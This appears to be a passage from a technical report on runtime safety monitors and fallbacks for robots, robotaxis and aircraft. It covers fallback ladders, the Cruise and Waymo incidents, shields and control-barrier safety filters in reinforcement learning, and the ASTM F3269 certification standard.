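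A margin of half a foot is reassuring only if the simulation is exact. The aircraft tests used the same model for the flight and for the monitor's predictions, so they provide little evidence of how the monitor would handle gusts or sensor errors. Mehmood and colleagues did add such uncertainty for the robots, and the monitor's calculation still took only about two milliseconds. Computing time may be a bigger obstacle for the aircraft. The aircraft simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, and the monitor had to decide every two seconds. At that speed, one computer handling all 15 aircraft in turn could simulate only about seven seconds ahead before each decision, so the work would have to be spread over several processors.

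### A ladder of fallbacks

A system can also have several fallbacks and try them in order. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, describe a robot for which a learned model proposes several possible movements at a time. A monitor with no learned parts discards any that would break a fixed rule, for example by hitting an obstacle or overloading a joint. If none is left, the robot works through a ladder of four steps:

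1. **Stop.** The robot carries out a braking manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance for every state in which it is allowed to operate.
2. **Recover.** It retraces its last movements to the most recent state in which it had an acceptable option.
3. **Replan.** It generates a larger and more varied set of proposals over a shorter period and checks them again.
4. **Escalate.** It requests a human operator and saves a record of what its sensors detected.

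The order makes sense because the robot becomes safe before it tries to resume its task. To keep the first step available, the monitor accepts a movement only if the robot could still brake safely at the end of it, which is the same idea as the recoverable set.

Zhong and colleagues argue that researchers should report both a system's collision rate and how often it uses its fallback. A robot that stops constantly will have few collisions, but it won't get anything done. The table shows some of their results for a simulated robot arm, as percentages of 600 attempts at household tasks.

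| Set-up | Succeeded | Collided | Got stuck | Used fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 54% | 18% | 12% | 0% |
| Simple collision check | 53% | 11% | 14% | 6% |
| Full monitor | 55% | 4% | 17% | 11% |
| Full monitor, learned ranking of proposals | 62% | 3% | 9% | 8% |
| Full monitor, random choice of proposal | 31% | 7% | 22% | 12% |

The full monitor cut collisions from 18% to 4%, but the robot got stuck more often. In the fourth row, a learned model also ranks the proposals by how likely they are to succeed without a collision. With the same monitor rules, the robot used its fallback less and got stuck about half as often. Better proposals can therefore improve availability without looser rules.

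The remaining collisions show that the guarantee covers only hazards in the monitor's model of the robot and its surroundings. Zhong and colleagues also recommend reporting how often the robot reaches each step of the ladder, but they report only one overall fallback rate. The breakdown matters because a robot that backs up and continues costs its owner far less than one that waits for an operator.

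### The robotaxi that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco badly injured a woman while carrying out its fallback. Koopman reconstructed the crash from two reports that Cruise had commissioned, one by a law firm and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

A human driver in the next lane hit the woman first and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and came to a stop 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over to reach its minimal risk condition, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Remote operators connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already moving.

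The fallback relied on the car classifying the crash correctly, which it failed to do. Cruise explained that the software classified the collision as a side impact and was programmed to respond to side impacts by pulling over rather than making an emergency stop. A mapping error contributed, because the software failed to detect that the car was already in the outermost lane. Exponent found no hardware or software fault in the usual sense, so the system apparently worked as designed, but in a situation its designers had not prepared it for.

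The fallback was also not independent of the original failure. The car had lost track of the woman just before it hit her, partly because its own body blocked its laser sensors' view. The software used that same tracking data to classify the collision. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software never identified them as belonging to a person.

A much cruder check limited the harm. One wheel spun because the woman's body was holding the car back, and the software treated this as a fault in the car's movement and stopped the car. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet. The check worked because it didn't depend on recognizing that a person was there.

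Koopman suggests that Cruise may have been reacting to criticism of earlier incidents, in which its stalled cars blocked traffic, when it designed its car to move again so soon after a collision. If so, the pressure to clear the road made the fallback itself more dangerous, though nobody had weakened the monitor or switched off a safety system.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. Cruise said a car with the new software would have stayed where it was, according to *ODI Resume* (2025), a summary of the investigation by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Cruise had stopped operating by the time NHTSA closed the case in January 2025. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision before it moves, even if it blocks the road.

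### The robotaxis that waited for help

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, ran into trouble on 20 December 2025 because its cars were waiting for remote assistance. A power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote operator to confirm that it is safe to go, and they stay put until they get an answer. On the robot ladder, this means they stop and escalate, with no step in between.

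In a filing to its state regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that the cars coped for the first few hours. From about 5 pm, operators received far more requests than usual and took longer to answer. Some cars waited at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which they could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo notes that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

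The cars got through most junctions. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Each decision to wait was reasonable for a single car, but the harm came from many cars waiting at once on roads that emergency services needed. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company's hotline for first responders. The city's dispatch centre called that line 31 times in all, according to The Voice of San Francisco, and emergency crews had to move some cars themselves.

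The assumption that a stopped car is safe has proved wrong. A car stopped at a junction is unlikely to hit anything, but it can delay an ambulance. Whether "stopped" counts as a safe state depends on where the designers draw the system boundary, because a boundary around the car alone excludes everyone stuck behind it.

The other failed assumption was that cars would need help at different times. Suppose each of 800 cars has a 1% chance of needing help in any minute, and an operator takes a minute to deal with a request. Typically about eight cars need help at once. If their problems are independent, more than 20 will need it in about one minute in 10,000, or roughly once a week, so a company might reasonably decide that 20 operators are enough. But if a power cut makes 400 cars ask at the same moment, the last one waits 20 minutes for an answer. Waymo had about 70 operators for some 3,000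 cars across the country, according to KQED.

The power cut may also have damaged the fallback directly. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that it knocked out mobile phone networks as well as traffic lights. A Waymo spokesperson quoted in LightSource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* blamed the delays partly on the outage's effect on local connectivity, although Waymo's later filing mentions only the number of requests. If both explanations are right, the same event increased the need for help and made it harder to reach. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a technology law centre, notes that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the road could mean freeing them in a particular order. That is difficult for a company that handles each car's request separately.

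Waymo's main change was to reduce the need for the fallback. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, and ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) quotes its director of product management saying that cars there won't need to contact remote assistance at dark traffic lights. A sudden rise in such requests now also alerts staff. Waymo described the confirmation rule as a precaution from its early days that no longer suited a fleet of its size. The change looks like a response to availability pressure, but the company had evidence that the check was often unnecessary, and it gave the cars extra information in its place.

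Neither "always clear the road" nor "always wait" would have been a safe rule in both cases, because Cruise's car should have stayed still and Waymo's cars should have moved. Koopman's advice to wait after a collision still seems sound, because collisions rarely happen to hundreds of cars at once, but cars that follow the same advice at dark traffic lights can block traffic across a city.

California now has a measure close to the fallback frequency that Zhong and colleagues recommend. The state's transport regulator, CPUC, noted in a decision on reporting rules that its robotaxi programmes had not required detailed information about stoppages. The figure of 1,593 uses the definition from that decision. Waymo has objected that without an expert review of each stop, nobody can be certain that the car needed help. The objection is fair, since a raw count doesn't separate necessary stops from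 false trips.

Other fleets have stalled too, for different reasons. More than 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped at the same time in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, according to *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026). Some passengers were stuck for up to 90 minutes, in some cases because they were afraid to step out into heavy traffic.

Waymo's updates for power cuts didn't help on 4 July 2026, when crowds leaving a fireworks show filled the roads of northern San Francisco. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that some of its cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic. Waymo said the cars had used up their batteries while idling in the congestion and had to be towed, according to *美国自动驾驶出租车独立日趴窝Waymo回应* (箫, 2026). Staying put is permanently safe only if a car can do it indefinitely, which these cars couldn't do on limited battery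 power.

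## Correcting one action at a time with shields and safety filters

In most of the designs described so far, a fallback takes control of the whole machine after a failed check and keeps it until the untrusted component can safely resume. Monitors called shields and safety filters instead correct a single action and leave the untrusted component in charge of the next one. A shield corrects a component that chooses from a short list of actions, such as opening or closing a valve. A safety filter corrects a component that sends a continuous command, such as a speed or a steering angle, and it can adjust the command slightly instead of replacing it.

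Correcting one action at a time removes the need for a rule about handing control back. But each correction must leave the system in a state from which another safe action is possible, so the monitor still has to account for what can happen after the current action.

### Building a shield from a rule and a model

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues used shields to protect agents during reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Before training starts, software computes the shield from a safety rule and a rough model of the agent's surroundings.

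Engineers write the rule in temporal logic, a notation for stating what must happen next, always or never. The software translates the rule into an automaton, a set of states and transitions that tracks as much of the past as the rule requires. A rule that a tank must never overflow requires no memory, but if a valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds after each change, the automaton has to count the seconds.

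The model is also an automaton. It lists the possible outcomes of each action but not their probabilities, and it can leave out anything irrelevant to the rule. Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out whether it is open or closed. The agent's task is to save energy, and it has to discover how the heater's consumption depends on the water level, because the model leaves out the heater.

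The software then combines the two automata into a game. On each turn, the environment makes any move that the model allows, and the system responds with an action. The system loses if it ever breaks the rule. The game treats the environment, such as a water tank, as an opponent because a strategy that works against the worst behavior the model allows also works against ordinary behavior.

Solving the game gives the winning region, the set of states from which the system can obey the rule forever whatever the environment does. The shield allows an action only if every possible outcome is in the winning region. The winning region is similar to the recoverable set, but a recoverable set depends on one particular fallback, while the winning region includes every state from which some strategy would work. With a shield, a weak fallback therefore can't cause false trips, although a pessimistic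 model can.

### When the tank's valve may open

The tank must always hold more than 0 and less than 100 litres, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds. Working backwards from an overflow, in whole litres, gives the upper limit. In the worst case, 2 litres flow in every second and nobody uses any water.

- If the valve has to stay open for one more second, the system loses at 98 litres or more, because the level could reach 100.
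- If it has to stay open for two more seconds, the system loses at 96 or more, because the level could be 98 with a second to go.
- If the valve is closed and about to open for three seconds, the system loses at 94 or more.

The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. If the valve opens at 93, the level could rise to 95, 97 and then 99 before the valve can close. The shield also forbids closing the valve below 4 litres, because closing it stops the inflow for three seconds, in which 3 litres could flow out. The software found the same limits by solving a game with 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

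The tank's safety depends on the valve as well as the water level. At 97 litres, the system can still keep the tank safe if the valve is closed, because the valve can stay closed, but not if the valve opened a second ago.

The shield can still forbid a harmless action. If someone is running a bath and drawing 1 litre a second, opening the valve at 94 litres would be safe, because the level could rise only to 97 in three seconds. The shield forbids it anyway, because the model allows the outflow to stop at any moment. Alshiekh and colleagues prove a property they call minimal interference, which means the shield forbids an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and with events so far, that action could lead to a violation that no later action could rule out. Making this shield more permissive would require either weakening the guarantee or improving the model, for example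 by adding a rule about how quickly the outflow can change.

### Limiting the choice or replacing it

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose any action and replaces it only if it is unsafe. With the tank at 95 litres and the valve closed, both shields keep the valve closed. The preemptive shield offers only "keep closed", while the post-posed shield substitutes "keep closed" if the agent chooses "open".

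The post-posed design works with a finished agent, even if its developers never planned for a shield. However, when several safe actions are available, the basic version picks a substitute arbitrarily, and that action may be useless for the task.

In Alshiekh and colleagues' remedy, the agent submits a list of actions in order of preference, and the shield carries out the first safe one. If a robot ranks north first, then east, then south, and there is a wall to the north, the shield sends it east. The shield picks an action outside the list only if every listed action is unsafe. A substitute from the list suits the task, even though the shield has no information about the task.

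When a shield replaces actions during training, the designer has to decide what the agent should learn from each correction. Suppose the robot proposes north, the shield sends it east, and the move earns a reward. The agent can credit east with the reward, but it also has to learn something about north. The designer can either punish the agent for proposing north or give north the same reward as east. If both get the same reward, the agent learns to value them equally, because proposing north always sends it east, and it has no reason to stop proposing north. Punishment doesn't guarantee that the final policy is free of unsafe actions either, so Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on after training in both cases.

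They tested shields on four kinds of simulated task.

| Task | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robot on a grid | Avoid walls and a moving opponent, and don't stay on a bomb for more than two steps | Only unshielded agents broke the rules |
| Car driving round a block | Don't hit a wall | The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training |
| Seaquest, an Atari submarine game | Surface before the oxygen runs out, but not early without a rescued diver | The shield prevented all violations and didn't change performance |
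| Hot-water tank | Keep to the level and valve limits | Agents with and without a shield found the best policy, but shielded agents found it much sooner |

On the larger of two grids, only an agent that ranked three actions and received no punishment for unsafe proposals found the best path. The training method that gave the agent the least reason to avoid unsafe actions therefore performed best, as long as the shield stayed on. The problems were small, and the designers could model them accurately. Each shield for the grids and the car took at most two seconds to compute.

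### Training with the shield or adding it later

*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) found that agents trained under a shield that offered them only safe actions generally did better than agents trained without a shield and corrected by one only in use. The tasks included cruise control, a voltage converter and an industrial oil pump. An engineer who already has a working agent may still prefer to add a shield to it rather than train it again.

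The table gives Brorholt and colleagues' results for cruise control, where a car had to follow another as closely as possible without hitting it. Lower cost is better. They also tried several ways of choosing among the safe substitutes for the agent that received its shield late.

| Agent | Cost | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Shield added later, random safe substitute | 11,371 | 13.5 |
| Shield added later, substitutes chosen to reduce interventions | 11,791 | 11.4 |
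| Shield added later, substitutes chosen to reduce cost | 10,768 | 17.4 |
| Shield added later, substitutes chosen by the agent's preference | 11,493 | 14.6 |
| Trained under the shield | 6,912 | Not applicable |

The agent trained under the shield had a 39% lower cost than the agent with random substitutes, whereas the best choice of substitutes lowered it by only 5%. Brorholt and colleagues explain that an agent trained without a shield may learn an unsafe strategy that the shield later overrides. For example, a car might learn to follow very closely and brake late. Once a shield makes it brake early, the car ends up in situations it hasn't learned to handle well. An agent trained under the shield instead learns the best strategy among those the shield allows.

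The substitutes that reduced cost also led to the most interventions. The number of interventions is therefore a poor measure of how much a shield disrupts the task, and minimizing it alone could make the system less useful.

Some agents in these experiments had no shield but received a penalty during training whenever they broke the safety rule. Larger penalties made them safer but did not guarantee safety. But an agent that has trained only on safe actions has not learned to avoid unsafe ones, so it needs its shield as much as an agent whose actions a shield corrects afterwards.

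### Adjusting a continuous command

A speed command can be a little too high, and the natural correction is to lower it a little. The usual tool for this is a control barrier function, written h, which measures how much room the system has left. It is positive inside the safe region and zero at the edge. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) demonstrated the approach on cruise control and lane keeping. If the untrusted component proposes a command u₀, the filter carries out the command u that solves this problem:

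minimise ‖u − u₀‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh.

The first part keeps the new command as close as possible to the proposed one. The second limits how fast the remaining room may shrink, with the constant α setting the limit as a fraction of that room per second. At the edge of the safe region, where h is zero, the room may not shrink at all, so a system that starts inside the region stays there.

Suppose a robot is 5 m from a wall and has to stay at least 2 m away. The room left is h = 5 − 2 = 3 m. If the robot drives at the wall at speed v, then dh/dt = −v. With α = 1 per second, the condition becomes −v ≥ −3, or v ≤ 3 m/s. If the untrusted component proposes 5 m/s, the filter sends 3 m/s. A check that only blocked unsafe commands would send nothing, and the robot would stand still 3 m from the limit.

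As the robot approaches the wall, the limit falls with the remaining room. After one second, 1.1 m of room is left and the limit is 1.1 m/s. A larger α lets the robot approach faster. At α = 2 the limit would be 6 m/s, so the filter wouldn't alter the original command. The filter changes only the speed toward the wall. If the robot is moving along the wall at 2 m/s while it approaches at 5 m/s, the filter lowers the approach speed to 3 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

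For a velocity command and a single constraint like this one, a short formula gives the corrected command, so the computer doesn't need to run a search at each step. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) use the formula to filter commands for thousands of simulated robots at once. They also work out how the guarantee weakens when the filter acts at intervals instead of continuously.

A system can also become unsafe between checks when its commands come from a list. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for cruise control that can cancel a command, delay it, or insert one that the controller never sent. In the example, the car has to stay more than 10 m behind the car in front, and the monitor allows acceleration only when the gap is at least 100 m. The controller sends a command to accelerate after 1 second,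 when the gap is slightly too small, so the monitor delays the command by 0.29 seconds until the gap is large enough. Later it cancels another command to accelerate. At about 10.7 seconds, between two of the controller's commands, it inserts a command to slow the car.

### Fewer corrections or smaller ones

For a shield, "minimal interference" means intervening as rarely as its model allows. A barrier-function filter instead makes each correction as small as it can, but it starts correcting earlier. If the robot by the wall could stop instantly, a last-moment check would let it drive at 5 m/s until it was exactly 2 m away. The filter starts slowing it at 7 m, so it takes 2.3 seconds to get from 5 m to 2.3 m from the wall, instead of about half a second. This filter is not fully transparent because it alters commands that would have been safe for a while longer.

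People may still prefer it. In *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025), 83 volunteers drove in a realistic racing simulator. One group had a filter that took over completely at the last moment, another had a filter that made small corrections earlier, and a third had no help. Both filters used the same learned estimate of danger, so they differed only in how they intervened.

The gentler filter intervened during 30.3% of the session, compared with 19.7% for the last-moment filter, but it changed the driver's commands less on average (0.184 compared with 0.305 on the study's scale). Drivers with the gentler filter felt significantly more in control than those with the last-moment filter, and not significantly less in control than those with no filter. It clearly reduced accidents compared with unassisted driving. Drivers also had fewer accidents with it than with the last-moment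 filter, but that difference could have been due to chance.

The result matters for availability pressure because it suggests that people object more to large, abrupt corrections than to frequent ones. A designer who wants people to keep a filter switched on might accept more interventions in exchange for gentler ones. But the drivers were volunteers recruited at a university, the simulator gave them no sense of motion, and the study didn't measure whether they would have switched the filter off.

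### Planning a few moves ahead

Finding a suitable function h can be hard, particularly for a machine near its physical limits. A predictive safety filter instead uses a model to predict several steps ahead. A common version searches for a short plan whose first command is as close as possible to the proposed one and which ends in a state known to be safe. Black-Box Simplex also relies on a checked plan, but it only accepts or rejects a command, while a predictive filter can adjust it. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) applied the idea to racing cars, where an overly cautious filter increases lap times.

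More recent work has tested such filters on a real car and tried to reduce the computation they need. In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026), a person tried to race a full-size car round an oval track. The filter slowed the car before the turn and changed the steering by up to 0.6 radians, or about 34 degrees, to keep it on the track. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a filter without an explicit model of the machine. In benchmark tests, it intervened less than the alternatives and needed much less computation than filters that use a model. The method includes a mathematical test for whether the filter will stay safe, but the test doesn't yet cover uncertainty about how the machine behaves.

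### What happens without the filter

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes three ways to combine a filter with learning. A developer can add the filter only after training, but then the agent may never learn to act safely. The developer can instead train the agent with the filter on. This makes training safer, but the agent may come to rely on the filter. The third way is to train with the filter on and also penalise the agent whenever the filter corrects it, so that it learns to propose safe actions itself.

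Yang and colleagues measured how much difference this makes. They trained a simulated robot to reach a goal among obstacles and tested each version in 1,000 random layouts. The table shows how often each version succeeded.

| Training | Filter on in test | Filter off in test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
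| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

The agent trained with only a filter performed almost as well as the best agent while the filter was on, but with the filter off it did worse than an agent that had never had one. Similarly, in the inverted-pendulum experiment of Phan and colleagues, networks trained on substituted actions failed every test without their fallback. Substitution can hide how unsafe an agent's proposed actions are, so someone who judged the agent by its record under the filter could badly underestimate the danger of switching the filter off.

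A penalty during training greatly reduces this danger. Yang and colleagues trained a humanoid robot with both the filter and the penalty, then ran it without the filter, because the filter needs accurate measurements that a walking robot may not have. The robot avoided obstacles even when its operator's commands would have made it walk into them, and it climbed stairs 0.3 m high. But in the simulated task, removing the filter raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%, so it is better to use the penalty with the filter than to replace the filter with it.

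Depending on a filter need not reduce an agent's performance if the filter always stays on. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* for a perfect filter, which replaces every action that would make safety impossible to guarantee and changes no others. The agent can still do anything a safe agent could do, so the best policy under the filter earns as much reward as the best safe policy. The proof requires the same filter in training and in use, and it covers long-run performance, not how quickly the agent learns.

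In tests on a simulated car, one filter simulated taking each proposed action and then trying to stop. It allowed the action only if the car would come to rest safely. The car never broke a safety rule, even during training, and its final performance matched or exceeded that of agents trained by other methods. An agent trained without its filter may keep proposing actions that the filter overrides, which causes the chattering seen in Simplex systems.

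Training can also reduce the number of corrections. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) describes a drifting car whose filter made heavy corrections early in training and fewer as the agent improved. Even with the early corrections, some attempts ended because the car strayed too far from its path. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains robots for competitive tasks with the filter they will later use, so they learn to avoid unnecessary overrides.

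### Where shields and filters fail

**The model can be wrong.** In Alshiekh and colleagues' game, any event that the model rules out counts as a win for the system, because no shield can prepare for everything. Suppose the water pressure rises and the open valve lets in 3 litres a second, more than the model allows. The safety proof is still correct for the model, but it no longer applies to the tank. If the valve opens at 93 litres, the tank could take in 9 litres before the valve may close, and overflow.

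When nobody can write a model, the shield can learn from mistakes. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that builds a model from the agent's experience and updates the shield during training. This greatly reduced harmful events, but the shield has to allow untried actions so that the agent can explore. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) proposes keeping a list of disastrous actions and the situations in which they happened. A fleet can share the list so that no vehicle repeats another's mistake, but each mistake still has to happen once, and the action that caused a crash may have come long before it.

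**The problem can be too large to solve.** Dividing two quantities into 100 steps each gives 10,000 states, and dividing six this way gives a trillion. According to Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, the standard exact method for computing a filter doesn't scale beyond about six continuous quantities. The simulated car in their tests reported more than 40.

Brorholt and colleagues found that rigorous analysis takes a lot of computing time even for a bouncing ball described only by its height and speed. Computing a shield took 41 hours with a tool that encloses every possible motion, but 19 minutes by simulating a few sample points in each small region. The faster method did not prove the shield safe, so they tested the shield in a million runs. They used an agent that chose random actions because a trained agent might have behaved too well to test the shield hard. They found no violations, but a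 shield computed with coarser regions and fewer samples did allow an unsafe run.

For larger systems, researchers usually train a neural network to estimate which actions are safe. These estimates can be wrong. *FAITH* (2026) trains such filters for complex robots and acknowledges that its safety theorem doesn't cover the learned version. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) makes the filter more cautious when its recent predictions have been poor. In simulations this led to fewer violations than a fixed threshold, but the paper calls the guarantee soft. Like a neural-network switch, a learned filter may also be as hard to verify as the component it checks.

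**There may be no safe action left.** The robot by the wall could change its speed instantly, but a real robot's brakes are limited. To follow the filter's falling speed limit from 5 m, it would have to brake at 3 m/s² at first. If its brakes managed only 1 m/s², it would need 4.5 m to stop from 3 m/s and would end up 1.5 m inside the margin. The filter's problem then has no solution, because the safety condition requires harder braking than the robot can manage. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to find regions where this conflict can't occur, but only for machines with linear equations of motion. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that a filter needs its own fallback for when the calculation fails. A system that corrects single actions may therefore still need a way to take over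 completely.

**The corrections can stop all progress.** Suppose a robot's goal is behind a long, flat wall, and the untrusted component always commands it to go straight toward the goal. The filter removes the part of the command that would take the robot too close to the wall, so the robot slides along the wall until the goal is directly on the other side. There the whole command points into the wall, so the filter removes all of it and the robot stops. If someone pushes the robot to one side, the same commands bring it back to the same spot.

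*Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) notes that a filter can create several such resting points, some of them stable, and that the outcome depends on both the main controller and the barrier function. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) also studies filtered systems that circle endlessly or drift away without limit. A robot stuck at the wall is no more useful to its user than one whose commands the filter had blocked. The fault is easy to miss because the filter finds a safe command at every step and never triggers its fallback. Designers therefore need a separate check that the robot is making progress.

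## How ASTM F3269 turns the parts into a certifiable system

To get an aircraft with a working monitor and fallback approved, its maker still has to show a regulator where they protect the aircraft, how quickly they react and how thoroughly engineers have verified them. F3269, from the standards organisation ASTM, sets out how to do this. The latest edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), replaced the first edition of 2017, and a catalogue still listed it as active in June 2026. ASTM's committee on unmanned aircraft wrote the text with drones in mind, but it may also suit some crewed aircraft and ground systems.

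Aviation normally relies on design-time assurance. Before an aircraft flies, its maker documents how it specified, built and tested each piece of software and hardware. F3269 is for parts that lack this evidence, such as a neural network or a car component with a long service record whose source code isn't available. The standard calls any such part a Complex Function, even if it is simple.

The standard leaves most of the numbers to the designers, who turn its general requirements into specific ones for their own aircraft, write these into the aircraft's specification and verify them. Following the standard doesn't guarantee approval. A first-edition passage in the marked-up text from ASTM (2021), which shows the changes since 2017, says the applicant and the aviation authority should agree on which standards to use.

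### Following one signal

One of the standard's appendices covers the machine-learning autopilot mentioned earlier, which Nagarajan and colleagues describe as continuing to learn in flight to improve how it flies. Suppose the aircraft must never bank more than 60 degrees, the trigger threshold is 45 degrees, and a sensor reports a bank of 46 degrees.

The reading goes first to the Input Manager, a trusted part that checks data before any other trusted part uses it. It first rejects impossible values. The standard gives the example of a compass heading stored as a 32-bit number, which could hold values far above 360 degrees. The Input Manager then compares independent measurements using a model of how the aircraft moves. For example, a jump in bank angle from 10 to 46 degrees in a tenth of a second would pass the range check but contradict a gyroscope that shows a slow roll. The Input Manager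 must also report the quality of its data, including accuracy and delay.

The monitor receives the checked reading and detects that it exceeds the threshold. It could also examine the autopilot's commands, but the standard doesn't require this if it monitors the aircraft's behaviour. In the draft that Nagarajan and colleagues discuss, the autopilot's command went directly to both the monitor and the switch. In the published standard, the monitor's copy goes through the Input Manager first, so that a malformed command is less likely to corrupt the monitor.

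The monitor signals the switch to use the fallback, which levels the wings. Only the monitor controls the switch, which must have exactly one source of output at all times. The standard therefore requires substitution, because a monitor that only blocked the autopilot's command would leave the switch with no output. The fallback can still end the flight, for example by opening a parachute, but it must issue its own command to do so.

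The Input Manager may be the easiest part to trust too much. Its checks catch impossible or contradictory readings, but they can miss an error that affects every sensor the same way. If ice blocks all the airspeed probes, their readings may agree and still be wrong. The monitor and fallback would then both act on the wrong speed, much as Cruise's car used the same faulty tracking data before and after its collision.

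### Four ways a flight can go

The standard calls the range up to the trigger threshold the nominal region. The recovery region lies between the threshold and the safety limits, from 45 to 60 degrees in this example. The standard describes four scenarios, all of which start in the nominal region with the untrusted component in control.

| Scenario | What happens with the autopilot |
|---|---|
| a | The bank stays below 45 degrees, and the autopilot keeps control |
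| b | The bank passes 45 degrees, the fallback reduces it, and the autopilot takes over again |
| c | The fallback keeps the bank below 60 degrees but can't return control, perhaps because the autopilot keeps demanding a steeper turn |
| d | The fallback can't stop the roll, the bank passes 60 degrees, and the whole runtime assurance system has failed |

Scenarios b and c are both safe, but the user loses the autopilot for a few seconds in b and possibly for the rest of the flight in c. A safety record that counted only scenario d would not show this difference.

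An aircraft banked at 50 degrees may already be rolling too fast for any fallback to stop it before 60, so the recovery region is not the same as the recoverable set. The standard therefore requires a threshold early enough for the fallback to keep the aircraft within its limits. The threshold may change during flight, so a designer could set it lower when the aircraft is rolling fast. According to the standard, moving thresholds can be imprecise and may need an extra margin.

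### Where the system is allowed to operate

Designers must also work out the system's coverage, which is the set of conditions in which the aircraft has both a working monitor and a working fallback. For each fallback, they find the conditions in which they can prove before flight that it keeps the aircraft safe. For each monitor, they find the conditions in which they can prove that it detects misbehaviour. If F₁, F₂ and so on are the sets for the fallbacks, and M₁, M₂ and so on are the sets for the monitors, the coverage is

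D = (F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …).

The symbol ∪ combines two sets, while ∩ keeps only the elements they share. Suppose an operator wants to fly a drone at any height up to 120 m, and its engineers have proved the following.

| Trusted part | Proven heights |
|---|---|
| Fallback that lands the drone | 0–40 m |
| Fallback that opens a parachute | 60–120 m |
| Monitor that uses a downward-facing radar | 0–50 m |
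| Monitor that uses air pressure | 30–100 m |

The fallbacks together cover 0–40 m and 60–120 m, and the monitors cover 0–100 m. The system's coverage is the overlap, 0–40 m and 60–100 m, and requirement RTAS-006 forbids using the system anywhere else.

The formula covers two thirds of the heights the operator wanted, but the drone can use only one third. It takes off from the ground and can't reach the upper band without crossing the gap between 40 and 60 m, so it has to stay below 40 m. Nagarajan and colleagues say designers can deal with a gap by developing a new monitor or fallback, or by ruling out operation there. A parachute proven from 40 m upwards would raise the ceiling from 40 m to 100 m. A pressure monitor proven up to 120 m would add no usable height while the gap remained.

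Flying in a narrower range of conditions makes the drone less useful, but the operator knows the limits before take-off. A false trip interrupts a flight the operator expected to complete. Narrowing the range may therefore create less pressure to loosen the monitor than allowing flight in the excluded conditions with a fallback that intervenes too readily.

The formula combines all the monitors and all the fallbacks before comparing them, so it can miss a mismatch between a particular monitor and fallback. At 70 m, the drone has a proven monitor and a proven parachute, but the monitor might detect a fall too late for the parachute to open. Nagarajan and colleagues state a stricter condition, that the monitor must be able to trigger a suitable fallback. Designers who follow the standard must use its separate timing requirement to catch such mismatches.

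### How much proof the trusted parts need

Aviation grades functions by the harm their failure could cause, from level A for catastrophic harm to level E for no effect on safety. A higher level requires more thorough development and testing. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the trusted parts must meet the level that the function they guard would otherwise have needed. If steering an aircraft is a level A function and a neural network does the steering, the Input Manager, monitor, switch and fallback must all meet level A.

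The published standard is less direct. It requires the level set in the aircraft's specification and recommends basing that level on the hazards the untrusted component's failure would cause. This usually leads to the same result, because if the network's failure could destroy the aircraft, so could the failure of the parts meant to contain it.

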